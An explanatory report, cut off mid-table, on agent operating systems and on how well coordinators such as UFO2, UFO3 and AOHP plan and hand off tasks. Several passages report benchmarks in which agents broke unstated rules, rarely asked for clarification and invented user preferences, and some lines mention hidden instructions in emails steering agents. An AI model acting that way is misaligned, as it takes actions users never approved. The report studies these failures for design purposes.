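# Agent operating systems: how a language model could coordinate several applications, and how well the designs have been tested

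## What is an agent operating system?

An agent operating system is a proposed layer of software that lets programs built on language models plan work, use a computer's applications and share its resources under common rules. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the software works out which applications the goal involves, assigns each one a task and tracks the work until it is finished. Research groups have published such designs since 2023, only some with working code, and they use the name for rather different things.

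*AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request. Whenever the finance director emails a PDF invoice, the computer should find the total, compare it with the matching item in a budget spreadsheet and, if the two agree, draft a payment authorization. Today a person does this by hand. They open the invoice from the mail program, note the total, find the right row in the spreadsheet, and type the supplier and amount into a payment program. The person is the only connection between the three applications. They copy the figures between them and also use judgment, for instance by noticing that the invoice includes tax and the budget line doesn't.

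Under the proposal, the user would state the rule once and the software would store it. When a matching email arrived, the software would get the total from the mail program and the budget figure from the spreadsheet, then leave a draft authorization.

### What an ordinary operating system does

Windows, Android and Linux already coordinate programs, but at a lower level. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) lists an operating system's main duties as scheduling, memory management, handling files and devices, and access control. A laptop may have dozens of programs open and only a few processor cores. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, gives each program a short turn on a core and switches between them so quickly that they all seem to run at once. It also gives each program its own region of memory, which the others cannot read or overwrite.

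Programs can use the disk or the network card only through the kernel. A program sends the kernel a system call, a precise request such as "open this file", and the kernel checks whether the program has permission before carrying it out. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the original problem of operating systems as giving many programs the illusion of private resources while preventing them from corrupting one another.

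Most of a conventional operating system's services don't extend to what happens inside an application. The kernel records that the mail program has a file open, but not that the file is an invoice or that the invoice relates to a spreadsheet. In *UFO2*, a Microsoft-led project for Windows, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that operating systems give programs standard ways to handle files and network connections, but no comparable way to automate another application's windows and menus.

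### What an agent is

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It cannot open a file on its own. An agent is a program that runs the model in a loop and, as Steinder and Franke define it, lets the model decide the next steps on every pass.

In the invoice example, the program sends the model the user's request, a list of the available actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output names an action, such as opening the newest message from the finance director. The program carries out that action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit on time or money. All the text for one pass has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount it can process at once, so during a long task the program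 has to drop or summarize some of the record.

Unlike a spreadsheet or a mail client, such a program can respond to the same request with different actions on different runs, and nobody can predict how many passes a task will take or what it will cost. Steinder and Franke stress another difference, that agents act on the outside world, where a sent email or a completed bank transfer may be impossible to undo. Conventional operating systems don't distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

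Even so, most agents today run as ordinary applications. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers, received more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks in early 2026. It can read and write files, run commands, manage calendars and browse the web. Liu and colleagues object that the operating system grants permissions to a program like this as a whole. Once the program has access to the user's files, the operating system cannot reliably distinguish an action the user wanted from one triggered by a malicious email.

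### How an agent reaches an application

Suppose the agent now needs the budget figure from the spreadsheet. It can get it in several ways.

The most general method is to use the screen and the mouse. The agent takes a screenshot, the model finds the right row in the picture, and the program simulates clicks and keystrokes. This works with almost any software made for people, including software whose developers never considered agents, but it is fragile. Liu and colleagues point out that a screenshot shows the figure but not the structure behind it, and an update that moves a button can break the procedure. Zhang and colleagues add that most agents of this type operate the user's own desktop, so a long task can tie up the mouse and keyboard for minutes.

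Operating systems also have an accessibility interface, a service that lists the buttons, fields and text on the screen as structured data. On Windows it is called UI Automation. It gives the agent an entry for the cell, with its label and contents, so the agent does not have to interpret pixels. But the list can miss controls that an application draws in a non-standard way, so UFO2 combines it with image recognition.

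An application programming interface, or API, lets the agent use an application without going through its window. The spreadsheet's developer publishes functions that other programs can call, and the agent calls one to get the contents of a particular cell. This works only if someone has written the function the agent needs. The command line, where programs take typed instructions and return text, has the same limitation, but it suits work on files very well, and coding agents such as Claude Code use it constantly.

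The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which agents find and call outside tools and data sources. An MCP server for the spreadsheet would advertise a function for reading cells, and any agent that supports the protocol could send it a tool call, which is a structured request to run that function. This saves developers from writing a separate connector for every pairing of agent and application. The server often calls an ordinary API, and MCP doesn't give the agent powers that the application lacks. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the tool call to a system call and the MCP server to a device driver, the small program that lets an operating system work with a particular printer or camera. The comparison is apt for their functions but weaker for their guarantees. Steinder and Franke note that MCP standardizes how agents communicate without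 specifying how to make the resulting actions safe or reliable.

A system can offer several routes. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a modified version of Android, gives agents four: an API, a command line, structured screen data and the rendered screen. Its agent uses a compact text route when one exists and the rendered screen otherwise.

### Where the idea came from

Karpathy (2023), a former director of AI at Tesla, made the best-known version of the comparison with operating systems in a social-media post on 28 September 2023. Karpathy wrote that language models were turning out to be "the kernel process of a new Operating System", because they had begun to coordinate the input and output of text, sound and images, code that they could write and run, a web browser, and a searchable store of files. Karpathy also saw a parallel in the market, where a handful of competing models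 were acquiring app stores much as Windows and its rivals had. That November, Karpathy expanded the idea in an hour-long video, which Willison (2023), a software blogger, recommended partly for its section on security.

In December 2023, Ge, Ren and colleagues at Rutgers University turned the comparison into a scheme in *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps*, naming a counterpart for each part of an operating system. The model served as the kernel, the context window as memory, and tools as devices and software libraries. Agents were the applications, which users would be able to program in plain English.

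Later authors redrew the scheme, and the biggest change concerned the model itself. The table sets the Rutgers version beside one from June 2026.

| In an ordinary computer | Ge and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | no separate counterpart | language model |
| Operating system or its kernel | language model | agent runtime, the program around the model |
| Memory | context window | context window plus external memory |
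| Devices and their connections | tools | MCP and similar protocols |
| Applications | agents | agent applications and the experts who use them |

Treating the language model as the processor instead of the kernel changes which component enforces the rules. A kernel must refuse a forbidden request every time. A language model can't be relied on to do this, because its output varies from run to run and a sentence hidden in an email can steer it. If the model is only the processor, ordinary code around it can decide what is allowed.

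The Rutgers group had moved in this direction by 2024. In *AIOS*, Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) treat each language model like a processor core and give scheduling and permission checks to separate modules. Lin and colleagues still list AIOS among the systems that treat the model as the kernel, which shows how loosely people use these terms. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy likewise called the model "kind of like the CPU equivalent", but still described language models as complicated operating systems. Lin and colleagues propose to end the argument by separating a probabilistic part, where the model generates plans and text, from a deterministic part that schedules and controls. That division seems right for any system meant to draft payments.

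### Three meanings of the name

"Agent operating system" now covers at least three kinds of software.

One kind of agent operating system coordinates applications. It interprets the user's request, splits it into subtasks, assigns them and follows their progress, as the invoice example requires. In AgentOS, a written proposal, a component called the Agent Kernel does this. In UFO2, which is working software, a HostAgent does it by directing a separate agent for each Windows application. AOHP is also a coordinator, since it lets an agent combine several Android apps behind a single screen made for the task. The rest of this report is mainly about coordinators.

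AIOS manages resources for many agents. Without a scheduler, one agent can flood a shared model with requests while the others wait. AIOS addresses this problem, so it would be useful even on a server where nobody uses desktop applications such as spreadsheets.

The term can also mean a security layer beneath agents. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a mandatory checkpoint between agents and everything they read or change, with the ordinary kernel still underneath. They argue that the ordinary kernel is not enough on its own because it can check whether a program is allowed to write to a file, but not whether a planted instruction caused the agent to do so.

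These labels describe each system's main purpose, but the systems overlap. AgentOS would also ration access to models and filter hostile text, and AIOS also checks permissions. Steinder and Franke want their "Agent-OS" to route tasks, control access, maintain shared memory and keep records, and they say no such platform exists yet.

Several of these systems have similar names. Microsoft calls UFO2 a "desktop AgentOS", but it is unrelated to the AgentOS of Liu and colleagues, and AgentKernel is not the Agent Kernel inside AgentOS. Two other papers both use the abbreviation AOS. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes a control layer for agents that would work with Linux and Windows, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a similar layer for agents spread across many machines. Both build on conventional operating systems rather than replace them entirely.

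Li and colleagues call the projects above "operating systems for agents" and argue that, conversely, a coding agent is already a sort of operating system, because it divides the machine's resources among several activities, controls access to them through tool calls and keeps information from one session to the next. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each in existing agents. Only 11 had a full equivalent, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate levels of privilege and limits on resource use. So the resemblance that Karpathy noticed is much stronger in what operating systems do than in how they keep programs from doing harm.

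*OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar term "OS agent" for an agent that operates a computer or phone through the interfaces its operating system provides. One of its examples is Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets a model work directly on a user's computer. An OS agent uses the machine as a person would and needs no special system around it. An agent operating system is the layer that would direct or serve such agents. In UFO2, the agent that works in Excel is an OS agent, and the HostAgent, which decides when that agent gets a subtask, is part of the agent operating system.

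## How would a request become a plan?

In Liu and colleagues' design, AgentOS would have one place to speak or type a request, a component that works out what the user means, another that divides up the work, and a store of skills in place of applications. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no implementation or experiments, so nobody knows how well AgentOS would plan. Other groups have tested many of the abilities it would depend on, mostly in 2026, with mixed results.

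### From a sentence to subtasks

The user would make requests to AgentOS through the Single Port, a voice or text prompt that is always available and replaces the desktop. Icons, menus and windows would become secondary. The screen would stay nearly empty until the system had something visual to show, such as a chart, or needed the user to clarify something.

The Agent Kernel, the coordinator behind the port, has two interfaces. The northbound interface turns the user's speech, text or gestures into a structured intent, a machine-readable statement of the goal with its details filled in. It also keeps track of the conversation and handles interruptions. At the southbound interface, a group of agents splits the intent into subtasks and sends them through MCP to the ordinary operating system, which still runs but is hidden from the user. UFO2's HostAgent already splits requests into subtasks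 on Windows.

Skills would do the work that applications do now. The kernel would turn each of the user's plain-language rules into a skill that it can run alone or combine with others. It would also write some skills unprompted, by finding repeated sequences of actions in its logs and replacing each with a direct routine.

The paper's example of a rule is the finance director's invoice, but it gives only the user's sentence and no plan. The trigger would be a new message from the director's address with a PDF invoice attached. After that, a workable plan might look like this:

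| Subtask | Waits for | Data received | Data passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | the trigger | the PDF | supplier, item, total, whether tax is included |
| 2. Find the budget line | subtask 1 | supplier and item | row and budgeted amount |
| 3. Compare the amounts | subtasks 1 and 2 | total and budgeted amount | match or mismatch |
| 4. Draft the authorization | a match | supplier, total, row | an unsent draft |
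| 5. Submit the payment | the user's consent | the approved draft | payment reference |

The user asked for a draft, so the skill should stop after subtask 4. Payment needs separate consent, which should cover the exact supplier, account and amount in the draft. If any of these changes afterward, the system should ask again.

The user also hasn't specified whether tax counts in "if correct", what to do about a mismatch, or how to avoid a second draft if the director sends the same invoice twice. The northbound interface would need to raise these points when the user states the rule, because the user may be away when the email arrives.

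Chains of this length are hard for many models. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models 750 tasks on 121 real MCP servers and counted a task as solved only if the model completed it in all three attempts. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51%. Average success across all 24 models fell from 39% on chains of one or two tools to 13% on chains of five or more. Sixteen of the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and none was a top model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do in late 2026. I expect the drop with length to hold up better than the scores themselves as models improve.

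### "Book my usual flight for that conference"

This request, also from the paper, doesn't identify the flight or the conference. AgentOS would look both up in a personal knowledge graph, a store of facts about the user with labeled links between people, events, places and habits. The kernel would update the graph using voice logs, screen content and location.

The graph might link the user to a conference in Lisbon through a registration email, and the conference to three days in May. It might also hold eleven past bookings, nine of them morning departures with an aisle seat. The kernel would take "that conference" to mean the event the user mentioned most recently, and look for a pattern in the bookings to interpret "usual". If the user had never flown to Lisbon, the kernel would apply their habits from other routes. The structured intent would contain the cities, dates and preferences,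 and the plan would be to search, filter the results, and ask the user before paying.

The two halves of the request require different abilities. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preference inference, which finds a pattern across many browsing sessions, from episodic grounding, which finds one past event. Its memory system summarizes each episode, groups similar episodes, and has a model describe the habit behind each group. The system did better at both abilities than the other memory systems tested.

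Liu and colleagues cite *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) on inferring preferences from a user's history. *Persona2Web* gave web agents requests such as finding a doctor "in my usual area", along with about 2,000 history entries for each of 50 invented users. No agent succeeded without the history, and the best succeeded 13% of the time with it. Some agents made up preferences. One limited its search to results rated four stars and above, though nothing in the history supported that.

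Misreading the user caused only some of the failures. Even when the request spelled out every detail, the three strongest models averaged 24%, because they also had to operate live websites. Those models, which included o3 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025.

Newer tests still show a gap. In *AdaptArena* (2026), GPT-5 reconstructed users' profiles from records of their behavior, and the profiles covered about 52% of the true preferences. Habits also change, and *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added, removed and altered preferences between tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model tested without extended reasoning, averaged 46% when it could see the full history, and succeeded on all four attempts at only 27% of tasks. Its average fell to 43% with one memory system in place of the full history, and to 42% with another. A knowledge graph would also come between the model and the full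 history, and it would have to do better than these memory systems.

### Choosing a skill

A user might accumulate hundreds of overlapping skills. To choose among them, Liu and colleagues suggest a two-tower recommender, a design common in online shopping. One model turns the request and its context into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second model does the same for each skill's description, code and constraints. The system then ranks the skills by cosine similarity:

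cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| × |s|)

Here q is the request's vector and s is the skill's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In practice, the vectors have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the request "draft an authorization for this invoice" becomes q = (2, 2, 1), which has Euclidean length 3.

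| Skill | Vector | q · s | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | (6, 6, 7) | 31 | 11 | 31/33 ≈ 0.94 |
| Draft a payment authorization | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 3 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Resize a photo | (−2, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

The ranking correctly excludes the photo skill, but it places the skill that spends money above the one the user wanted. Both skills concern invoices and payments, and a small difference in the vectors decides their order. Liu and colleagues propose adjusting the vectors whenever a user aborts or corrects a task, but by then the wrong skill has already started. It would be safer to exclude every skill that can make payments before ranking the rest.

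*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes retrieval, which cuts a large library down to a few candidates, from selection, which decides what to run. Similarity to the request suits retrieval better than selection, but it can still miss a skill that the task depends on, as *SkillDAG* (2026) describes. For instance, a skill for signing in to the payment program may look nothing like a request about an invoice.

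*SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever of this kind. The retriever finds the 20 nearest skills by cosine similarity, then uses a second model to read each one alongside the request and keep the best five. On 89 tasks, an agent without skills passed 35% of the checks on average. With SkillSeek, it passed 48% when choosing from 192 curated skills. When choosing from 34,000 public skills, it passed 41% or 44%, depending on the second model. Keyword search reached 43% and 42%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but vector search showed no clear advantage over keyword search.

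Loading every skill and letting the model choose does not help either. With all 192 skills in the context window, the agent did no better than with none and cost 59% more. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills, and in most of the failed runs with the larger libraries, the model called no skill at all.

When two tools do the same job, trivial details can affect which one a model chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models pairs of email tools. When the only difference was that one tool's "to" field was renamed "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1–10% of the time. When only the tools' names differed, models often chose whichever was listed first. But when the request included a copy recipient and only one tool could accept it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. This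 favors stating requirements explicitly in a structured intent, such as "create a draft; do not submit", over relying on a tool's general resemblance to the request.

Large catalogs add to the difficulty. Success in DynamicMCPBench fell by 16 to 23 points when Kamiński and colleagues placed the necessary tools among the full catalog of 1,168. Making the right tool more prominent may not be enough. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined wrong choices by fairly small models. In 80% of them, the model's attention (the internal weighting of its input) was highest on the correct tool. Moving or repeating that tool in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the errors.

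### When the intent is wrong or the plan changes

If a coordinator misidentifies what the user wants, it can do harm even when it carries out every subtask perfectly. The obvious protection is to ask the user. Liu and colleagues also want to avoid constant interruptions, but they give no rule for when to ask.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do with incomplete instructions. In 48 tasks, the researchers removed the goal, the context or the rules about permitted actions, or made them ambiguous. Five models, each running in four agent programs, succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions. Their success rate fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing.

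When the instructions left out rules, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but they broke the unstated rules every time, so their success rate was zero. The agents also seldom asked for missing information. Three of the four agent programs asked a question in only about one in ten of the runs with incomplete instructions, and the fourth did so in about a quarter. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the rules were missing. In the invoice case, the agent might never ask about payment if the user forgot to say "don't pay yet".

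Telling a model to ask more often is a crude remedy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They propose training models on when and what to ask. Timing matters because an agent that asks late may already have sent an email based on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

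A personal knowledge graph would solve only part of this. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, found that agents with more of the user's history asked fewer needless questions but got no better at recognizing what was still unresolved. The graph could therefore reduce needless questions in AgentOS without making it much safer.

Plans also change partway through. Suppose the user says "use the revised budget" after the system has drafted the authorization. Subtask 1 is still valid because the invoice is the same. Subtasks 2, 3 and 4 depend on the old budget, so the system should discard their results and run them again. If it has already submitted the payment, replanning cannot reverse it. Liu and colleagues assign interruptions to the northbound interface and propose restoring earlier snapshots after mistakes, but they don't explain how the kernel would decide which results to keep.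 It would need at least a record of dependencies like the one in the table.

Stored skills are exposed to changes over longer periods. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded tool calls on live servers, 33% of the completed calls gave identical results. Nearly all the others worked but returned something different. If a skill stores "row 14" of the budget and someone later inserts a row above it, the skill could therefore use the wrong row without raising an error.

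### What would count as success?

Liu and colleagues argue that one could learn little about a system like this from processor load and crash logs. They propose to track task completion, the accuracy of tool calls, hallucinations, "context drift" and failures to resolve ambiguity. Their central measure is intent alignment, the gap in meaning between the user's underlying goal and the agent's actions. They give no formula, scale or threshold for it.

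To measure that gap, a tester needs to know the user's goal independently of the agent's interpretation. One method the paper recommends comes from *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025). One model receives a vague question such as "What is the forecast?" A second model plays the user and has the full question, which names a product, a warehouse and a month. After they talk, a third model compares the first model's final question with the full question and scores it, mostly on scales of 1 to 5. The experiment used 200 such dialogues about supply chains, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all three roles. This method tests whether a system has understood a request, but not what it then does.

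For the invoice task, the tester could write down the complete goal in advance, which is to create one draft per invoice, include tax, and submit nothing. Afterward, ordinary code could check that the right draft exists and search the action log for a payment. AM-Bench scores its tasks this way. It checks separately whether the agent completed the work and whether it obeyed the rules, and a run must pass both checks to succeed. The flight task is harder to score because several bookings might suit the user. Testers could ask real users to write down their preferences beforehand, or to choose between the agent's booking and alternatives without knowing which one the agent made.

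The other measures need similar decisions. A test of ambiguity has to include clear requests as well as vague ones, or an agent that always asks for clarification will get a perfect score. A fixed list of correct tools would penalize valid alternatives. In DynamicMCPBench, 15.5% of the required tool actions could be done with two or more different tools. The paper does not define context drift. One workable measure would be the step at which an agent first breaks a rule it was given at the start of a long task, such as "never submit a payment".

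## How are subtasks handed to applications?

AgentOS has not been implemented, but two other systems have working code for handing subtasks to applications. UFO2, which a Microsoft-led team published in April 2025, runs on unmodified Windows, so it depends on what applications already expose to other programs. AOHP, which came out in June 2026 from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the University of Hong Kong, modifies Android and can add services that standard Android lacks.

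### The HostAgent and its five states

UFO²'s HostAgent chooses which application to use and when, and hands each subtask to that application's own agent, called an AppAgent. The Excel AppAgent, for example, has its own functions and can look up help documents and records of earlier successful runs. Developers can also wrap an outside agent as an AppAgent. In *UFO²*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from screenshots. They changed its input only by showing it a single window instead of the whole desktop.

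The agents exchange results through a blackboard, a shared memory that all of them can read. It is append-only, meaning agents can add entries but can't alter old ones. This gives developers a full record for debugging. But if someone corrects a figure in a spreadsheet halfway through a task, the old figure stays on the blackboard beside the new one, and the model has to work out which is correct.

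According to *HostAgent*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for the project, each pass gives the HostAgent's model the user's request, a list of open applications, screenshots of the desktop, the subtasks so far, the plan and the blackboard. The model then outputs the next subtask, the application to use and a status.

The status matters because the HostAgent is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and can move between them only along set paths. The paper gives it five states:

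| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| CONTINUE | The model examines the desktop and chooses the next subtask |
| ASSIGN | Ordinary code starts the right AppAgent and hands control to it |
| PENDING | The HostAgent waits for the user to answer a question |
| FINISH | All subtasks are complete, and the code cleans up |
| FAIL | The HostAgent cannot go on, and either recovers or aborts |

The released version has two more, which Microsoft's *HostAgent State Machine* lists as CONFIRM, for requesting approval, and ERROR, for software faults.

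The model chooses most of the moves by putting a status such as ASSIGN in its output. Ordinary code then makes the move and blocks any that the design doesn't allow. After ASSIGN, for instance, control can pass only to an AppAgent. This resembles the division between probabilistic and deterministic parts that Lin and colleagues recommend, but here the deterministic part controls only whose turn it is. The model still determines whether the work is done, so the HostAgent can reach FINISH even if a form contains the wrong number.

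### From a spreadsheet to a web form

Zhang and colleagues' own example of a cross-application task is taking data from a spreadsheet and entering it in a web form. Suppose a user asks UFO2 to copy a new supplier's details from Excel into a registration form in the Edge browser. Microsoft's documentation traces a similar task from Word to Excel, and the steps here follow the same pattern:

| Step | Agent and state | What happens |
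|---|---|---|
| 1 | HostAgent, CONTINUE | The model splits the request into two subtasks and selects Excel |
| 2 | HostAgent, ASSIGN | The code starts an AppAgent for Excel and connects it to the blackboard |
| 3 | Excel AppAgent, CONTINUE | The agent finds the supplier's row and writes the details to the blackboard |
| 4 | HostAgent, CONTINUE | The model receives the result and selects Edge |
| 5 | HostAgent, ASSIGN | The code starts an AppAgent for Edge |
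| 6 | Edge AppAgent, CONTINUE | The agent copies the details from the blackboard into the form |
| 7 | HostAgent, CONTINUE | The model checks the result against the request |
| 8 | HostAgent, FINISH | The session ends |

Nothing went wrong in this example, so PENDING and FAIL don't appear. If the workbook contained two suppliers with the same name, the HostAgent could enter PENDING, ask which one the user meant, and return to CONTINUE with the answer. AppAgents have their own PENDING state, which in the paper is also used to get consent before a risky action. According to Microsoft's *AppAgent State Machine*, an AppAgent asks for missing information only if a setting allows questions, and otherwise makes its best guess.

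If the website rejected the supplier's tax number, the Edge AppAgent would report FAIL and return control to the HostAgent. Microsoft's page is inconsistent about what happens next. In its text and diagram, the HostAgent retries the subtask or tries another approach, but in its code, the HostAgent moves to FINISH, which would end the session with the form half complete.

UFO2 also limits the number of subtasks and steps to prevent endless loops. The sample settings in Microsoft's documentation overview, *UFO²*, allow ten subtasks per session and 20 steps per subtask.

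### Finding the controls

To fill in the form, the Edge AppAgent needs a list of the controls on the screen. UFO2 first gets the type, label and position of every visible, enabled control from UI Automation, the Windows accessibility interface. It then runs a screenshot through OmniParser-v2, an image-recognition model, to find the controls that UI Automation missed.

Most ordinary buttons turn up in both lists, so UFO2 has to remove duplicates. It compares the rectangles around two controls by their intersection over union (IoU):

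IoU = area inside both rectangles / area inside at least one

If a control detected in the screenshot has an intersection over union (IoU) above 10% with any control from UI Automation, UFO2 discards the screenshot's version. For example, if the two sources place the same 100 × 30 pixel button 20 pixels apart horizontally, the rectangles share 2,400 square pixels and together cover 3,600. The IoU is 67%, so UFO2 keeps only the UI Automation version. A 20 × 20 icon inside a 400 × 40 toolbar has an IoU of 2.5% with the toolbar, so UFO2 keeps both.

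The rule can discard controls that UI Automation doesn't list. For example, a custom-drawn 60 × 30 button inside a 200 × 40 panel scores 22.5%, so UFO2 loses the button if UI Automation lists only the panel.

UFO2 marks the remaining controls on the screenshot, and the model selects one of them. Image recognition helps find controls that accessibility data misses. For a version that used accessibility data alone, Zhang and colleagues attributed more than 62% of failures on one Windows benchmark to controls it hadn't detected. They single out LibreOffice, a free office suite, for following accessibility standards poorly.

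### Calling a function instead of clicking

UFO2 has a component called the Puppeteer, which calls an application's API when a function exists for the job. If there is no such function or the call fails, it uses clicks and keystrokes instead. In one of the paper's cases, exporting an Excel sheet as a CSV file (a plain-text table) took five steps through the menus, compared with one call to a function named "save_as".

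Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 of these functions by hand for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. These were favorable cases because Microsoft's office programs already have an interface for outside control. The fallback could also repeat an action. If a function submits the supplier form but the connection drops before it returns, the AppAgent could treat this as a failure and click "Submit", sending the form again.

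Clicking is slow mainly because of the model calls, which took about ten seconds each in the 2025 tests. At one call per field, a form with ten fields would take more than a minute and a half. UFO2 can instead get several actions from a single call. Before each action, ordinary code checks through UI Automation that the control is still visible and enabled. If it isn't, UFO2 stops and the model plans again from the current screen.

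In one example, the model planned to click "Paste", "Quick Style" and "Grid Filled" in turn. After the second click, the control for the third was no longer there, so UFO2 stopped after two actions. The check takes little computation and catches a common problem, but it only establishes that a control is available, so it would not stop an AppAgent from typing the wrong postcode into the right field.

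### A second desktop

UFO2 runs its agent in a Picture-in-Picture desktop, which leaves the user's mouse and keyboard free. It uses Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling another computer, to connect the machine to itself. This opens a second desktop in a window with its own mouse and keyboard input, so the user can keep writing a letter while the agent fills in a form. The user can follow or cancel the agent's work from a small panel.

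Zhang and colleagues compare this window to a sandbox, a closed space where a program can do no outside harm, but it protects against little more than stray clicks and keystrokes. Applications in the second desktop run with the user's identity, credentials and network access, so an agent there can presumably delete or send the same files as the user. It is also unclear how many people can use the feature, because the paper presents it as built but Microsoft's *Welcome to UFO³ Documentation* still listed it as planned in January 2026.

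### What changed in UFO3

Microsoft published a successor, UFO3, in November 2025. UFO2 runs subtasks one after another on a single Windows computer, while UFO3 splits a request across several Windows, Linux or Android machines and works on different parts at the same time. Each machine has its own agent. On Windows that agent is UFO2, which Microsoft still maintains, so UFO3 adds a level above the HostAgent without replacing it. For the supplier form, UFO3 would probably pass the whole request to UFO2, which would handle it using the same five states.

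*UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sequential plan with a directed acyclic graph, a set of subtasks joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow makes one subtask wait until an earlier one has ended, until it has succeeded, or until some other condition holds. If a user wants the error logs from three servers summarized in a spreadsheet, the three collection subtasks can run together while the spreadsheet subtask waits for all of them. Across 55 test tasks, an average of 1.72 subtasks ran at once, and UFO³ took 31% less time than a sequential version. The saving is useful but modest, since many steps have to wait for others.

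The new coordinator, called the ConstellationAgent, has four states: START, CONTINUE, FINISH and FAIL. It draws up the graph in START and revises it in CONTINUE as results arrive. It no longer needs an ASSIGN state because a separate program, the orchestrator, now sends subtasks to the machines. It also has no PENDING state, so any formal pause for the user happens in a lower-level agent such as UFO2.

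If the model edits a plan while machines are carrying it out, the orchestrator could start a subtask just as the model removes it. UFO3 therefore hands out no new subtasks during an edit. Subtasks already under way continue, and the orchestrator merges their results into the new graph before it hands out more. UFO3 also forbids edits that would create a loop or alter a subtask that is running, completed or failed. The paper supports these rules with a formal model, which covers the bookkeeping but not how well the subtasks are done.

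The invoice task needed this kind of dependency graph when the user switched to the revised budget. But UFO3 can't reopen completed subtasks, so the ConstellationAgent would have to add new ones to look up the revised figure and compare it.

If a machine disconnects, the orchestrator marks that machine's unfinished subtasks as failed, and the ConstellationAgent revises the plan. A laptop might have submitted the form just before it disconnected, so a careful plan would include a check for an earlier submission before trying again.

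### How AOHP reaches an Android app

AOHP keeps Android's existing apps and hardware support. Zhao and colleagues describe no counterpart to the HostAgent's states. In their tests, OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, chose each step, and AOHP provided better ways to carry it out.

AOHP offers four routes to a service (API, command line, structured screen data and rendered screen) because different tasks suit different routes. In the researchers' tests, for example, moving a file between folders takes a single command, while setting a photo's brightness to +57 in a gallery app requires using the app's screen. For screen work, AOHP removes display details the agent doesn't need. It also provides a closed environment where the agent can run its own code, such as a calculation over a large file, and return only the answer to the model.

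Android normally ties an app's activity to the phone's display, so an agent that opens an app interrupts whatever the user is doing. AOHP can run the app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. Several apps can then work in the background while the user watches a video. These apps all draw on the same memory and add to the phone's heat. Zhao and colleagues leave the rules for sharing those resources to future work.

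Phones also show some information only briefly, so an agent may miss a pop-up message that vanishes between two screenshots. AOHP saves such messages in a buffer and lets agents subscribe to them. In one test task, the agent has to text a colleague about the room for a meeting, change the meeting's start time in the calendar while waiting, and fill in the room when the colleague replies. The agent doesn't have to keep opening the messages app to check for a reply.

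An agent can lose track of files when a task moves between apps. If it taps "Save" on an attachment, the screen may not show where the file went. AOHP reports the change in storage to the agent as structured data. The agent can then open the file directly or send it to another app through Android's usual sharing screen.

AOHP's most visible addition is the generated task screen, which Zhao and colleagues call a service entrance. A shopping screen might combine results from several stores, so the user never opens the stores' apps. The screen relies on a task schema, which states the goal (such as comparing shoes within a budget), and a service graph, which connects the goal to functions in particular apps. A presentation policy determines which results the user sees and which stay with the agent.

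Each function in the graph has a description of its inputs, outputs, preconditions and side effects. AOHP can therefore search all the stores at once but require the user's confirmation for a purchase. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the accuracy of these descriptions. If a developer labels a function as a search when it also reserves the item, AOHP could run it without the user's confirmation.

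### Comparing the routes

UFO2 and AOHP both prefer direct functions and keep the screen in reserve. The table sets out why.

| Route | What the app's maker must provide | What tends to break it | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | A function for the job | A changed or withdrawn function | The values that the function returns |
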